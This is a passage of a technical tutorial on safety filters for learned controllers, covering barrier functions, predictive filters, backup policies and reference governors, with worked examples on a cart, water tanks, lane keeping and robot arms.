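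Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is the most general method for nonlinear systems. For each state, it computes the smallest distance to failure along the trajectory under the best possible control and the worst possible disturbances. The kernel is the set of states where this number is not negative. For a cart moving towards the limit, the number is 1 − p − v²/2.

Standard solvers compute this set on a grid, which has Mⁿ points for n state variables with M grid points each. At 100 points per variable, the cart, with two state variables, needs 10,000 points, and a system with six needs a trillion. Each added variable multiplies the memory required by a hundred. Chen and Tomlin (2015), in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*, put the practical limit at about five dimensions. They also showed how to exceed this limit without losing accuracy when a system splits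 into independent parts. More recently, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) still describes the grid method as impractical in real time. For systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switching, computing the exact set is also undecidable in general, so no algorithm can succeed in every case.

But a filter doesn't need the largest set, since any control invariant set inside the safe set will do. Hobbs and colleagues give an example with the cart's dynamics, in which position and velocity must both stay between −1 and 1. The control law u = −p − v, clipped to the permitted range, keeps the state in the ellipse

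1.2p² + 0.2pv + 1.1v² ≤ 1.

This ellipse covers about 75% of the largest control invariant set and can be written in one line, but a filter based on it intervenes in some states where it doesn't yet need to.

Another option that needs little computation is a backup manoeuvre, such as full braking. A state is acceptable if starting the manoeuvre there avoids failure and brings the system to a state it can hold, such as standing still. The program simulates only one trajectory instead of computing a set over the whole state space. For partly random systems, Gros and Zanon (2019), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning Using NMPC and Policy Gradients*, replace the single trajectory with the set of all states that could occur at each step. Predictive safety filters use this kind of check, whereas barrier functions rely on a formula for the set.

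### Would a tighter fixed bound be enough?

Given all this trouble, it is fair to ask whether a smaller fixed set of outputs would do instead. Sometimes it would.

A second tank has an outflow equal to a tenth of its water level. At level 4 it loses 0.4 units a minute, just like the first tank. But its outflow rises with the level and would equal the maximum inflow of 1 at level 10, so this tank never overflows. With identical clipping, 10 minutes at full inflow from level 4 fills the first tank but raises the second only to 7.8.

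For linear systems, we can calculate when this works. Let g(t) be the effect on the limited quantity, after time t, of a brief unit pulse in the output. If the system starts from rest and the outputs stay between −c and c, the quantity can never exceed

c ∫ |g(t)| dt,

with the integral taken over all t ≥ 0. In the second tank each pulse fades as e^(−t/10), the integral is 10, and c = 1 gives the limit of 10. When the integral is finite, a small enough c protects the state for good. A cart under a stable tracking controller also has a finite integral from the reference to the position, as long as its motor doesn't saturate, although overshoot can carry the cart past the largest reference.

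The first tank's integral is infinite because adding water doesn't make the tank drain any faster. Limiting the inflow to 0.4 would still prevent overflow, but only because the drain rate is also exactly 0.4. If the drain slows to 0.3, the tank overflows after an hour.

For the cart without a tracking controller, the effect of a pulse on the position grows with time, so no symmetric bound on acceleration keeps the cart safe over an unlimited run. Tightening the bound also weakens the brakes. With accelerations limited to between −0.1 and 0.1, a cart at velocity 1 needs a distance of 5 to stop, rather than 0.5. A one-sided rule that forbids acceleration towards the wall leaves the brakes at full strength, but a cart that is already moving may still coast into the wall. Requiring full braking at all times would keep every cart in the kernel safe, but the carts would reverse away from the wall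 forever. Friction doesn't help either, because it limits the cart's velocity but not the distance it can travel.

A fixed bound works for the cart if the run is short. If the cart starts from rest at p = 0 and its acceleration is at most 0.02, it gets no further than p = 1 in 10 units of time. For the unstable system, however, any bound that permits u = 0 allows every non-zero state to grow, and tightening the bound also shrinks the set of states that the controller can hold.

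## Output filters whose limits depend on the state

No fixed bound on the cart's acceleration keeps it off the wall indefinitely, but the bound can change with the state. At every step, the output filter computes the set of acceptable accelerations for the current position and velocity, called the admissible output set, and projects the policy's proposed acceleration onto it. A designer can find this set by learning a model of the next step from data, writing down a formula called a barrier function, or having the filter plan ahead at every step.

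We can compare the methods in a single state, where the cart is at p = 0.8 with velocity v = 0.6 and the policy proposes full acceleration, u = 1. Full braking would stop the cart at 0.8 + 0.6²/2 = 0.98, so the state is just inside the viability kernel. If the cart coasts for more than 0.033 units of time before it brakes, it will pass p = 1.

### A learned model of the next step

The safety layer that Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2018 needed no equations of motion. They picked a safety signal c(x), a measured quantity such as a temperature that had to stay below a limit C, and predicted its next value with the model

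c(x′) ≈ c(x) + g(x)ᵀu,

where x is the current state, x′ the next one and u the output. A small neural network computed the vector g(x), which describes how strongly each component of the output affects the signal. The network could depend on the state in any way, but the prediction was always linear in the output, so the outputs that satisfied the limit formed a half-space.

To train the network, Dalal and colleagues ran 1,000 episodes of random outputs per task, ending each one at a time limit or at the first violation. Ten hidden neurons were enough. When they held a single random output for a whole episode, the predictions became more accurate, but the safety layer performed worse. One possible reason is that a constant push also determines the velocity, so the network's estimate of the present output's effect includes motion that earlier outputs caused. The network would then fit the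 data well but mispredict the effect of changing the output.

With μ(x) as the policy's proposal, the correction is

λ = max(0, (g(x)ᵀμ(x) + c(x) − C) / g(x)ᵀg(x)),

u = μ(x) − λg(x).

This is the half-space formula again, and the multiplier λ grows with the predicted excess over the limit.

When there were several signals, the layer computed a multiplier for each and applied only the correction with the largest multiplier. This gives the true projection only if at most one limit is active, meaning that it holds with equality at the corrected output. Suppose two walls meet at a right angle, the limits are u₁ ≤ 0 and u₂ ≤ 0, and the policy proposes (1, 0.5). The multipliers are 1 and 0.5, so the layer corrects only the first component and sends (0, 0.5), which still violates the second limit. Dalal and colleagues did not see this problem near corners in their tests. For systems where limits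 overlap, they suggested learning one model for the smaller of the two distances, or solving the full quadratic program.

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two of them, the policy moved a ball towards a changing target by setting its velocity, in one dimension and in three. The ball had to stay between 0 and 1 in each coordinate, and the layer began correcting at 0.1 and 0.9. In the other two, the policy flew a spaceship to a target by setting its thrust, once between two parallel walls and once inside a diamond formed by four walls. In these tasks, the layer began correcting 0.05 from a wall, and the corridor was 1 wide.

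The layer had no violations in any of the ten training runs for any task. For comparison, the same learning algorithm ran with a penalty near the walls, at six widths of the penalised zone. At every width, a significant share of episodes ended in a violation, and no width was best across the tasks.

The result does not carry over to the cart. Let the safety signal be its position, and suppose the filter even knows the exact motion over a step of 0.1. For u = 1 it predicts

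0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.005 = 0.865,

which is well below 1, so it passes the policy's proposal unchanged. The velocity is now 0.7, and full braking would stop the cart at 1.11. The filter passes u = 1 once more, which brings the cart to 0.94 at velocity 0.8. From there, even full braking leads to a position of 1.015 one step later, so no admissible output is left.

The linear model does slightly worse than this exact check because it has no term for the distance the cart covers by coasting. If the training accelerations are random and average zero, the best fit is g = 0.1²/2 = 0.005, and the predicted position is 0.805. The linear model fits the ball almost perfectly, since the ball's output is a velocity and its change in position is the output times the step length.

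In the spaceship tasks, the margin had to make up for what the model left out. For the cart, a margin of 0.05 leaves room to stop from a velocity of up to √(2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.32, but stopping from 0.6 takes a margin of 0.18. Dalal and colleagues acknowledged that the goal may be unachievable in general, because some outputs have long-term effects. They claimed success only for systems where correcting one or a few outputs is enough, given a reasonable margin. The record of no violations therefore holds for the speeds and margins of those four tasks, and a designer with a faster or heavier machine would have to recalculate the margin.

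### Barrier functions

A barrier function builds the stopping distance into the limited quantity itself. Nagumo's theorem, with h positive inside the set to be kept and negative outside, requires only that h not decrease on the boundary. A filter that waited until then would have to switch abruptly from doing nothing to full intervention, so the barrier condition applies throughout the set:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

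where α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The usual choice is α(h) = γh with a constant rate γ > 0. The condition then implies h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so h may shrink towards zero but never gets past it.

Ames and colleagues trace this form back through several stricter ones, some of which required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere in the set. Under that rule, the cart could never reduce its margin, however large, and could do hardly any useful work.

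For a system of the form dx/dt = f(x) + G(x)u, the chain rule gives dh/dt = ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·G(x)u, which is linear in u. The admissible outputs again form a half-space, and the filter solves the quadratic program

minimise ½‖u − μ(x)‖² subject to ∇h·f(x) + ∇h·G(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)).

The program looks much like the one in the learned safety layer, but that layer's inequality limits only the next position, whereas Ames and colleagues state a theorem that covers all later times. If every state has a permitted output that satisfies the condition, and the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary, then any Lipschitz control law that obeys the condition keeps the set forward invariant.

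The set also attracts nearby states. Outside it, h is negative and −α(h) is positive, so the condition forces h to rise, and the filter steers the system back if noise pushes it slightly out. Conversely, if some control law can keep a closed and bounded set invariant, then h satisfies the barrier condition on that set for some α, again provided that the gradient of h is nonzero on the boundary. In principle, the method therefore works for any such set.

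For a cart moving towards the wall, the stopping-distance function h = 1 − p − v²/2 changes at the rate −v(1 + u), so the condition with α(h) = γh becomes

u ≤ −1 + γh/v.

At p = 0.8 and v = 0.6, h is 0.02. With γ = 1 the bound is −1 + 0.02/0.6 = −0.967, so the filter turns full acceleration into almost full braking.

The rate γ determines how early the filter starts to limit the policy's output. At p = 0 with the same velocity, h is 0.82 and the bound for γ = 1 is 0.37, so the filter already limits the output a full unit from the wall. With γ = 10 it wouldn't interfere at p = 0, and at p = 0.8 the bound would be −0.667. Any positive rate keeps the cart safe in continuous time, but a digital controller holds its output constant between steps. With γ = 20 the bound at p = 0.8 is −0.333, and a cart that keeps this output for a step of 0.1 can no longer stop before 1.019, which is past the wall.

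When h ≥ 0, the bound is never below −1, so full braking satisfies the condition and the program has a solution that the motor can deliver. Ames and colleagues give a general recipe for systems with limited actuators. It starts with an evasive manoeuvre, such as swerving or braking hard, and defines h(x) as the smallest safety margin that would occur if the manoeuvre started in state x. Under mild smoothness conditions, h is a barrier function and the manoeuvre is always admissible. With full braking as the manoeuvre and 1 − p as the margin, the recipe gives the cart's h.

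Few systems have such a simple formula. A program can simulate the manoeuvre instead, but the filter also needs the gradient of h, which takes more computation to find numerically as the number of state variables grows. If the equations of motion are polynomials, a program can also search for a polynomial h. A solver certifies the required inequalities by writing certain expressions as sums of squares, which can't be negative. Some of these expressions contain products of unknowns, so the search usually fixes some of the unknowns and solves for the others, then swaps the two groups and repeats.

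Engineers have used barrier functions on different kinds of machines. In the adaptive cruise control that Ames and colleagues describe, the barrier function is h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the vehicle ahead, v is the following vehicle's speed and τ is the minimum time gap between them. They also describe walking robots that must place each foot on a stepping stone. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) applies the method to the VISTA F-16 jet.

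### When the output acts only through a derivative

The plain distance to the wall, q = 1 − p, doesn't work as a barrier function for the cart, because its rate of change, −v, doesn't contain the acceleration u. The acceleration first appears in the second derivative. The number of derivatives needed before u appears is called the relative degree, and it is typically 2 for limits on position.

A higher-order barrier applies the condition twice. Requiring dq/dt ≥ −k₁q gives

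v ≤ k₁q.

This is a new limit, and its margin k₁q − v does respond to the acceleration. Applying the barrier condition to this margin with a second rate k₂ gives −k₁v − u ≥ −k₂(k₁q − v), or

u ≤ k₁k₂q − (k₁ + k₂)v.

Ames and colleagues call this form an exponential barrier function and extend it to any relative degree. Their guarantee requires positive rates and a starting state that satisfies the intermediate limit. In our state, v = 0.6 and q = 0.2, so k₁ must be at least 3. The guarantee also requires an output that satisfies the final inequality at all times, and whether one is available depends on the cart's brakes.

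Here is what happens for three pairs of rates if the policy keeps proposing u = 1 and the motor delivers at best −1:

| k₁ and k₂ | Is v ≤ k₁q at the start? | Bound on u at the start | Motion of the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | No | −1.0 | Brakes fully at first, then more and more gently; passes p = 1 at velocity 0.24 |
| 3 and 3 | Yes, just | −1.8 | Brakes as hard as it can, but the filter relaxes too soon; passes p = 1 at velocity 0.02 |
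| 4 and 20 | Yes | 1.6 | Accelerates at first, then cannot brake hard enough; passes p = 1 at velocity 0.16 |

All three filters fail to keep the cart in the safe set, although full braking would have stopped it at 0.98. With low rates, the starting state is outside the set that the theorem covers. With higher rates, it is inside, but staying there may take more braking than the cart can produce. On the edge of the intermediate limit, where v = k₁q, the cart has to decelerate at k₁v. With k₁ = 3 and a velocity of 0.6, the required deceleration is 1.8.

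Some pairs do work from this state. With rates of 4 and 7, for example, the cart brakes fully from the start and stays short of the wall. But the filter's bound falls as low as −1.6 on the way, so the theorem doesn't guarantee this result. The formula for the higher-order barrier doesn't contain the motor's limit, whereas the stopping-distance barrier does. A designer who uses the higher-order form therefore has to check separately that the actuators can satisfy it in every state the system may visit.

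### Predictive safety filters

Another approach needs no formula for h. Before it passes an output, the filter looks for a complete plan that starts with this output and ends somewhere safe. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set this up as an optimisation problem over the next N outputs:

minimise ‖u₀ − μ(x)‖

subject to

- x₀ = x, the current state, and xᵢ₊₁ = F(xᵢ, uᵢ) for each step;
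- every planned state in the safe set and every planned output in U;
- x_N in a terminal safe set.

They also confine the plan to states and outputs for which the model is reliable. The filter sends only u₀ to the machine. At the next step it measures the state and plans again, so the rest of each plan is needed only to show that a safe continuation exists.

The terminal safe set extends the guarantee beyond the N planned steps. It is a set of safe states, such as a region around a stable resting point, from which the designer already has a controller that keeps the system safe indefinitely. The set can be small and crude because the planned steps bring the system to it.

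For the cart, the terminal set contains all states with p ≤ 1 and v ≤ 0, where the output u = 0 leaves the cart at rest or moving away from the wall. Each step is 0.1 long, and the plan must respect p ≤ 1 between steps too. With N = 7, the output closest to the policy's u = 1 that still has a safe continuation is −0.65, followed by six steps of full braking. This plan stops the cart at exactly p = 1. The barrier filter with γ = 1 allowed an output of at most −0.967.

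Oh and colleagues call a safety filter *least restrictive* if it changes an output only when that output would take the state out of the largest control invariant set. The seven-step filter meets this standard in this state, but the barrier filter doesn't, because it would also change a proposal of −0.8.

The filter's output depends on the horizon, though. With N = 6, the cart can come to rest in time only by braking fully from the first step, so the filter sends −1. With N = 5, no plan brings the cart to rest in time, although the state is recoverable. A one-step plan without a terminal set is the same position check that let the cart accelerate.

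Suppose the filter found a plan at the last step and sent the plan's first output. If the model is exact, the system is now in the second state of that plan. The remaining N − 1 outputs still lead to the terminal set, and adding one output from the terminal controller makes a new plan of length N. If the terminal controller keeps the state in the terminal set, this new plan satisfies every requirement. So if a plan exists now, one also exists at the next step and, by repetition, at all later steps. For the cart, the guaranteed plan after the first step is six steps of full braking and then u = 0. The filter may choose a different plan if its first output is closer to the policy's new proposal.

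Wabersich and Zeilinger use a weaker assumption. Their terminal controller must keep the state safe, but the state may leave the terminal set. The extended plan may then not end in the terminal set, and the full-horizon problem can be solvable at one step and not at the next. When that happens, their algorithm plans over a shorter horizon, N minus the number of steps since the last success. The remainder of the old plan solves this shorter problem. If the filter finds no new full-length plan before the old one runs out, the terminal controller takes over. Storing the last plan would also help when the solver runs out of time.

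Both arguments hold only if the system is in the state the plan predicted. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, note that even minor deviations can make the filter fail, and add a recovery mechanism, a second planning problem that allows violations of the state limits but penalizes them. This second problem always has a solution, and following that solution drives the system back to states where the original problem can be solved.

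The drawback of a predictive filter is its computing time. The cart's plan has seven unknowns, but a plan for a machine with four actuators and a horizon of 50 steps has 200, and the controller must solve for all of them at every step. If F is nonlinear, the problem is usually non-convex too, and the solver may fail to find a plan that exists. The filter is then more restrictive than necessary, but still safe, because it can follow the old plan.

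### Backup policies

The filter avoids much of this computation if it only simulates a backup manoeuvre, which the designer fixes in advance as a control law called the backup policy. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) describes two ways to use the simulation.

Model predictive shielding, introduced by Osbert Bastani, switches between the learned policy and a backup policy. The filter simulates one step with the proposed output, then simulates the backup policy from there. If the backup reaches the base set, a small set known to be invariant, the filter passes the proposal; otherwise the backup policy takes control immediately. In the cart example, the proposed u = 1 would lead to the cart stopping at 1.11, so the filter rejects it and sends −1.

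A backup barrier function uses the same simulation to define a projection. Let C_T be the set of states from which the backup policy reaches the base set within a time T without leaving the safe set. This set is control invariant because following the backup policy keeps the system in it. The filter simulates the backup policy from the current state, so it doesn't need an explicit description of C_T. It also computes how sensitive each point on the simulated path is to small changes in the current state. With these sensitivities it can impose a barrier condition at each point, and each condition is linear in the current output.

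The backup policy's output satisfies all of these conditions, so the quadratic program has a solution within the actuator limits for every state in C_T. The problem with derivatives also largely disappears, because an output now affects where the cart will be half a second later. For a backup that brakes fully and then stands still, the conditions along the cart's path give the same bound as the stopping-distance barrier, u ≤ −0.967 for γ = 1.

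The next table gives the output that each filter sends in our state, and the point where full braking would stop the cart if it started one step of 0.1 later:

| Filter | Output sent | Stopping point one step later |
|---|---|---|
| One-step position check | 1 | 1.11 |
| Predictive filter, N = 7 | −0.65 | 1.00 |
| Stopping-distance or backup barrier, γ = 1 | −0.967 | 0.982 |
| Switch to full braking | −1 | 0.98 |

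The backup policy limits how permissive a backup filter can be. If the policy brakes at half strength, C_T excludes our state because the cart would stop at 1.16. A longer horizon T enlarges C_T by giving the backup policy more time, but it also adds conditions to the program. Hand-designed backup policies are easy to certify but often recover only a small part of the largest control invariant set.

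### A lane-keeping comparison

Yun and colleagues address this weakness by learning the backup policy, and they call their method PS2-RL. It has two phases.

In the first phase, reinforcement learning trains a policy to get the system to the base set quickly without leaving the safe set. A run that arrives safely after N steps scores β^N, with β slightly below 1, and any other run scores zero. With β = 0.92, the value used in the lane-keeping test, arriving in 10 steps scores 0.43 and arriving in 20 scores 0.19. Inside the base set, a simple linear controller takes over.

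Only this small set and its controller need a proof, because the filter counts a state as recoverable only if the learned backup reaches the set from that state in simulation. A badly trained backup makes C_T smaller but doesn't make the filter unsafe.

The second phase freezes the backup and trains the policy for the task, using the backup barrier's quadratic program as the policy's last layer. The guarantee doesn't depend on how well this training goes.

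The lane-keeping test simulates a vehicle whose state is its lateral position y, speed and heading. Twenty times a second, the policy sets the acceleration, up to 5 m/s² either way, and the turning rate, up to 1 radian per second. The safe set requires |y| ≤ 1.8 m and a heading within 60 degrees of the lane's direction. The reference deliberately leaves the lane, swinging 2.5 m to each side every 10 seconds at a speed of 5 m/s, so a good policy has to follow it only as far as the edge of the lane.

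Yun and colleagues compared eight methods:

- **Low and high penalty** use soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm, and subtract 1 or 1,000 from the reward for each step outside the safe set.
- **SAC-Lagrangian and CPO** (constrained policy optimisation) limit the expected total cost of violations, here to zero.
- **CBF-RL** filters the output with a barrier function found by the sum-of-squares method, and then clips the result to the actuator limits.
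- **Model predictive shielding** switches to a learned recovery policy. It had a horizon of 2 seconds, compared with 1 second for PS2-RL.
- **PS2-RL** ran once with the learned backup and once with an analytic one, which uses the base set's linear controller everywhere.

They trained each method ten times and ran every resulting policy for 1,000 episodes of 20 seconds. The tracking errors below are root-mean-square values, averaged over the middle half of the ten trained policies. An episode counts as a violation if the vehicle leaves the safe set at any time.

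| Method | Episodes with a violation | Furthest outside the lane | Lateral error | Speed error | Heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 98.2% | 8.12 m | 0.53 m | 2.14 m/s | 0.19 rad |
| SAC, high penalty | 0% | 0 | 1.11 m | 1.85 m/s | 0.15 rad |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 70.0% | 1.03 m | 0.52 m | 1.22 m/s | 0.12 rad |
| CPO | 35.8% | 76.94 m | 2.51 m | 4.44 m/s | 0.27 rad |
| CBF-RL | 0% | 0 | 1.75 m | 3.71 m/s | 0.23 rad |
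| Model predictive shielding | 2.2% | 0.67 m | 0.68 m | 0.48 m/s | 0.17 rad |
| PS2-RL, analytic backup | 0% | 0 | 0.97 m | 0.43 m/s | 0.15 rad |
| PS2-RL, learned backup | 0% | 0 | 0.53 m | 0.80 m/s | 0.11 rad |

A vehicle that drove straight down the middle of the lane would have a lateral error of 2.5/√2 = 1.77 m. One that followed the reference exactly up to 1.8 m, and stayed at 1.8 m whenever the reference went further, would have an error of about 0.35 m. CBF-RL was therefore hardly better than ignoring the reference. Yun and colleagues attribute this to its barrier function, which restricted the vehicle far more than necessary. PS2-RL with the learned backup closed most of the gap to the 0.35 m ideal.

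The two versions of PS2-RL differ only in their backup policy, so comparing them shows the effect of a better backup. Within one second, the analytic backup could return the vehicle to the backup set from 23% of a grid of safe states, and the learned one from 33%. With the learned backup, the lateral error fell from 0.97 to 0.53 m. The speed error nearly doubled, but the reward weighted lateral errors much more heavily, so the trade was favorable under that reward. In a separate run with a horizon of three seconds, the learned backup recovered 98% of the largest control invariant set at a speed of 5 m/s, as computed by Hamilton–Jacobi reachability.

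Model predictive shielding should in principle be safe as well, so its failures are the most surprising result in the table. Yun and colleagues suspect the cause was chattering, with the filter switching abruptly between the task policy and the recovery policy as the vehicle drove along the edge of the lane.

The high penalty also produced no violations in 10,000 episodes, without any filter, but that does not prove the policy is safe. In a second test, a drone with ten state variables had to follow a vertical loop that reached 3.5 m, half a metre above its height limit. The same penalty method broke the limit in about 0.1% of episodes, while both versions of PS2-RL again had no violations. When Yun and colleagues removed the projection from a policy trained with it, every episode ended in a violation, so the safety came from the projection and not from what the policy had learned.

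The drone shows another drawback of higher-order barriers. Its policy outputs thrust and three turning rates. Thrust appears in the second derivative of altitude, but the turning rates appear only in a higher derivative, so the barrier condition contains thrust alone. The filter therefore can't turn the drone to keep it below the ceiling, even when turning would be better. CBF-RL, which used such a barrier here, had a position error of 3.71 m, compared with 0.59 m for PS2-RL with the learned backup.

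The vehicle's program has two unknowns and 89 inequalities, and each decision takes 0.34 milliseconds on a graphics processor, well within the 50 milliseconds available per step. The proof makes two demanding assumptions, that a deterministic model matches the system and that the starting state is in C_T. The tests met both by design, because the simulator used the filter's own equations and Yun and colleagues accepted only starting states from which the backup could recover. They leave uncertain dynamics, limits that depend on camera images, and trials on real hardware to future work.

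## Limiting the reference: clipping and reference governors

When the policy sends a reference instead of an acceleration, the simplest safeguard is to clip the reference to r ≤ 1. The cart can still hit the wall, because clipping limits only where the cart comes to rest.

### Overshoot under a clipped reference

Suppose the tracking controller has ω = 1 and ζ = 0.5, the cart is at rest at p = 0, and the policy sends r = 1, the largest reference that the clip permits. The controller starts with an acceleration of 1, which the motor can just deliver. The cart reaches p = 1 after 2.4 units of time, still moving at 0.30, and turns round only at 1.163. From a standing start, the overshoot is a fixed fraction of the distance to the reference,

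e^(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)),

which is 16.3% for ζ = 0.5 and 53% for ζ = 0.2.

With ζ = 1, a cart that starts at rest does not overshoot, but one that is already moving can. If the cart again starts at p = 0.8 with v = 0.6, and ω = 1 and r = 1, the control law is the same formula as the higher-order barrier's bound with both rates at 1. The cart therefore passes p = 1 at velocity 0.24 again and peaks at p = 1.089. Full braking would have stopped it at p = 0.98.

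A weak motor can also make the cart overshoot when it starts from rest. With ζ = 1 and ω = 10, the formula initially gives an acceleration of 100, but the motor supplies only 1. By the time the formula gives less than 1, the cart is at 0.75 with velocity 1.22. It needs roughly another 0.75 to stop, so it peaks at about 1.51.

The policy can also change its reference at every step. For ζ = 0.5, the integral that bounds the effect of a varying reference on the position is 1.39. With references allowed anywhere from −1 to 1 and a strong enough motor, a policy that switches between the two extremes at the worst moments can therefore drive the cart almost to 1.39. For ζ ≥ 1 the integral is exactly 1, so clipping to ±1 keeps the cart within the limits if it starts from rest inside them and never saturates its motor. For ζ = 0.5, clipping to ±0.72 would be enough under the same conditions, but the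 cart could then never park closer to the wall than 0.28.

### Integrator windup

The integral term of a PID controller supplies the steady command that a machine needs even at zero error, such as the inflow of 0.4 that holds the leaking tank's level. But if the valve is already fully open, the error persists however large the command becomes, so the integral keeps growing, which engineers call windup. It then takes a long period of error in the opposite direction to bring the integral back down.

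Suppose the tank has a capacity of 10, starts at level 4, and receives a reference of 8. The controller sets the inflow to

u = e + 0.25 ∫ e dt,

where e is the reference minus the level, and the integral term starts at 0.4. The first command is 4.4, but the valve delivers at most 1. The level passes 8 after 6.7 minutes, when the integral term has grown to 3.7, so the valve stays fully open. It begins to close only at level 9.94, and the tank overflows after about 10 minutes, although the reference was never above 8.

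In a taller tank, the level would have peaked at 10.15. With an unlimited valve, the peak would have been 8.54, so most of the overshoot comes from the saturation. Freezing the integral while the valve is saturated, a common remedy, lowers the peak to 8.08. *Explicit Reference Governor for Continuous Time Nonlinear Systems Subject to Convex Constraints* (Garone and Nicotra, 2014) mentions such anti-windup schemes as a classical way to make an existing controller cope with limits. But freezing the integral doesn't guarantee a safe level. With a reference of 9.95, the level would still rise to 10.03 and the tank would overflow.

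### Policies that output joint targets

Learned robot policies often work the same way. The policy outputs a target angle for each joint, and a proportional-derivative (PD) controller turns it into a torque:

torque = K_P (target − angle) − K_D × angular velocity.

This is the cart's control law with an angle in place of the position. Clipping each target to the joint's range therefore doesn't bound the joint's angle, for the reasons that apply to the cart. The damping also depends on what the robot is carrying. For a single joint with moment of inertia I,

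ζ = K_D / (2√(K_P I)),

so a load that quadruples the inertia halves ζ. A joint that never overshoots from rest with an empty gripper (ζ = 1) would then overshoot by 16%.

*Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (Kiemel and Kröger, 2020) restricts the motion sent to the tracking controller more carefully. For each joint, the policy outputs a number from −1 to 1. At every step, the method computes the range of accelerations that the joint can safely have next and maps the policy's number linearly onto it, so −1 selects the lowest safe acceleration and 1 the highest. Expressing the range as target positions instead gives the same result.

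The limits cover position, velocity, acceleration and jerk (the rate of change of acceleration). The highest acceleration a position limit allows is the one after which the joint stops exactly at that limit if it brakes as hard as the other limits permit. This is the cart's stopping-distance rule with a limit on jerk added. The method computes the highest acceleration each limit allows and takes the smallest.

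The policy can change its output only at fixed times, so the braking manoeuvre can switch only at those times too. The method first solves for the manoeuvre as if it could switch at any moment, then moves the switching times to the next decision steps and solves again. Kiemel and Kröger compared it with Reflexxes, a motion library that assumes continuous control. At 300 decisions per second, the two gave almost identical trajectories. At 10 per second, the Reflexxes trajectory broke the position and velocity limits.

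They then trained policies to move all seven joints of a simulated KUKA arm as fast as possible. For comparison, they trained policies with soft penalties, which lower the reward gradually once a joint passes half of its position or velocity limit, and with hard penalties, which set the reward to zero when a joint breaks a limit. Each policy ran 1,000 times for five seconds. In the table, 1 stands for the limit.

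| Decisions per second and method | Runs with a violation | Average velocity | Highest position | Highest velocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 240, safe range | 0.0% | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 240, soft penalties | 8.0% | 0.51 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| 240, hard penalties | 52.7% | 0.71 | 1.43 | 1.56 |
| 20, safe range | 0.0% | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 20, soft penalties | 1.2% | 0.44 | 0.93 | 1.14 |
| 20, hard penalties | 41.5% | 0.58 | 1.14 | 1.69 |

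Using the safe range was also the fastest method, and at 240 decisions per second its average came close to the best possible value of 0.92. Kiemel and Kröger explain that penalties push the joints away from their limits, even though this task rewards working right up to them.

The guarantee covers the trajectory the method generates, which a separate controller then has to follow. In a second task, balancing a ball on a plate, the arm's actual acceleration differed visibly from the commanded one. Where the joint limits are hard, they need an extra margin for this tracking error. The controller follows slow changes better than fast ones. In the harder version of the task, the success rate was 99.4% at 20 decisions per second but only 0.5% at 240. Kiemel and Kröger also ran a policy for this task on a real robot, at 20 decisions per second. The method does not handle torque limits or collisions,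 which they addressed in later work.

### The reference governor

A reference governor predicts how the closed loop would respond if a proposed reference stayed constant. It accepts the reference only if the predicted response stays within the limits forever.

For a linear system with its tracking controller, the prediction is a formula. Let x be the state, including any internal state of the controller such as its integral, let g be the reference that the governor sends, and let y contain every quantity that has a limit. In discrete time,

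x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B g, y(t) = C x(t) + D g.

If g stays constant from the starting state x₀ onwards, then, as *Preview Reference Governors* (2021) writes it,

y(t) = C Aᵗ x₀ + C (I − A)⁻¹ (I − Aᵗ) B g + D g.

The first term is the fading effect of the starting state, and the other two are the response to the reference. Let O be the set of all pairs (x₀, g) for which y(t) stays within its limits at every t ≥ 0. If (x₀, g) is in O, the reference g can be left unchanged without y violating its limits.

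The theory of such sets goes back to a 1991 paper by Elmer Gilbert and Kok Tin Tan, who called them maximal output admissible sets. According to *Robust Data-Driven Output-Feedback Reference Governor with Quantified Model Uncertainty* (2026), they treated linear systems without an input, whereas a governor tests the state and the reference together. *Reference Governors and Maximal Output Admissible Sets for Linear Periodic Systems* (2018) explains that the designer can apply the theory to a governor by treating the reference as an extra state that never changes, so that the enlarged system has no input.

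O is defined by infinitely many constraints, one set for each future step. *Modeling and Constraint-Aware Control of Pressure Dynamics in Water Electrolysis Systems* (2025) gives Gilbert and Tan's conditions under which checking finitely many of them is enough. The closed loop must be stable, it must be possible to determine the whole state from the limited quantities over time (observability), and the value those quantities settle to must lie inside the limits by some small margin ε. There is then a step j* such that any response within its limits up to j* stays within them forever. Roughly, this is because after enough steps the response stays within ε of its final value, which is inside the limits by ε.

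The designer computes the list in advance with software that adds the conditions for one step after another until the new ones are redundant, meaning that the earlier ones already imply them. *A Reference Governor for Overshoot Mitigation of Tracking Control Systems* (2020) describes the usual test for redundancy, which solves a linear program.

#### The line search

During operation, let r be the reference that the policy currently asks for. The governor moves from its previous reference towards r along a straight line:

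g(k) = g(k−1) + κ (r − g(k−1)),

and picks the largest κ between 0 and 1 for which the pair (x(k), g(k)) is in O. With κ = 1 the policy gets the reference it asked for, and with κ = 0 the old reference stays in force. The search takes little computation because every condition on the list is linear in κ. Each one therefore gives a bound on κ after a single division, and the governor takes the tightest.

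The governor always has at least one acceptable choice, κ = 0, which keeps the previous reference. Suppose the pair (x(k−1), g(k−1)) was in O. Holding g(k−1) from state x(k−1) then produces a sequence y(0), y(1), y(2), … that stays within the limits. One step later the system is in the predicted state x(k), and holding the same reference produces the rest of that sequence, y(1), y(2), …, which is also within the limits. The pair (x(k), g(k−1)) is therefore in O, so κ = 0 is acceptable. Whichever κ the governor picks, the new pair is also in O, so the same argument applies at every later step.

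This proof does not depend on the policy's reference r, so the cart stays short of the wall even if r is a position far beyond it.

#### The governed cart

In the cart example with ω = 1 and ζ = 0.5, the cart starts at rest at p = 0 and the policy outputs the reference r = 1. A constant reference g makes the cart peak at 1.163g. Ignoring the small margin ε, the largest safe g is therefore 1/1.163 = 0.860, and the governor starts with this value.

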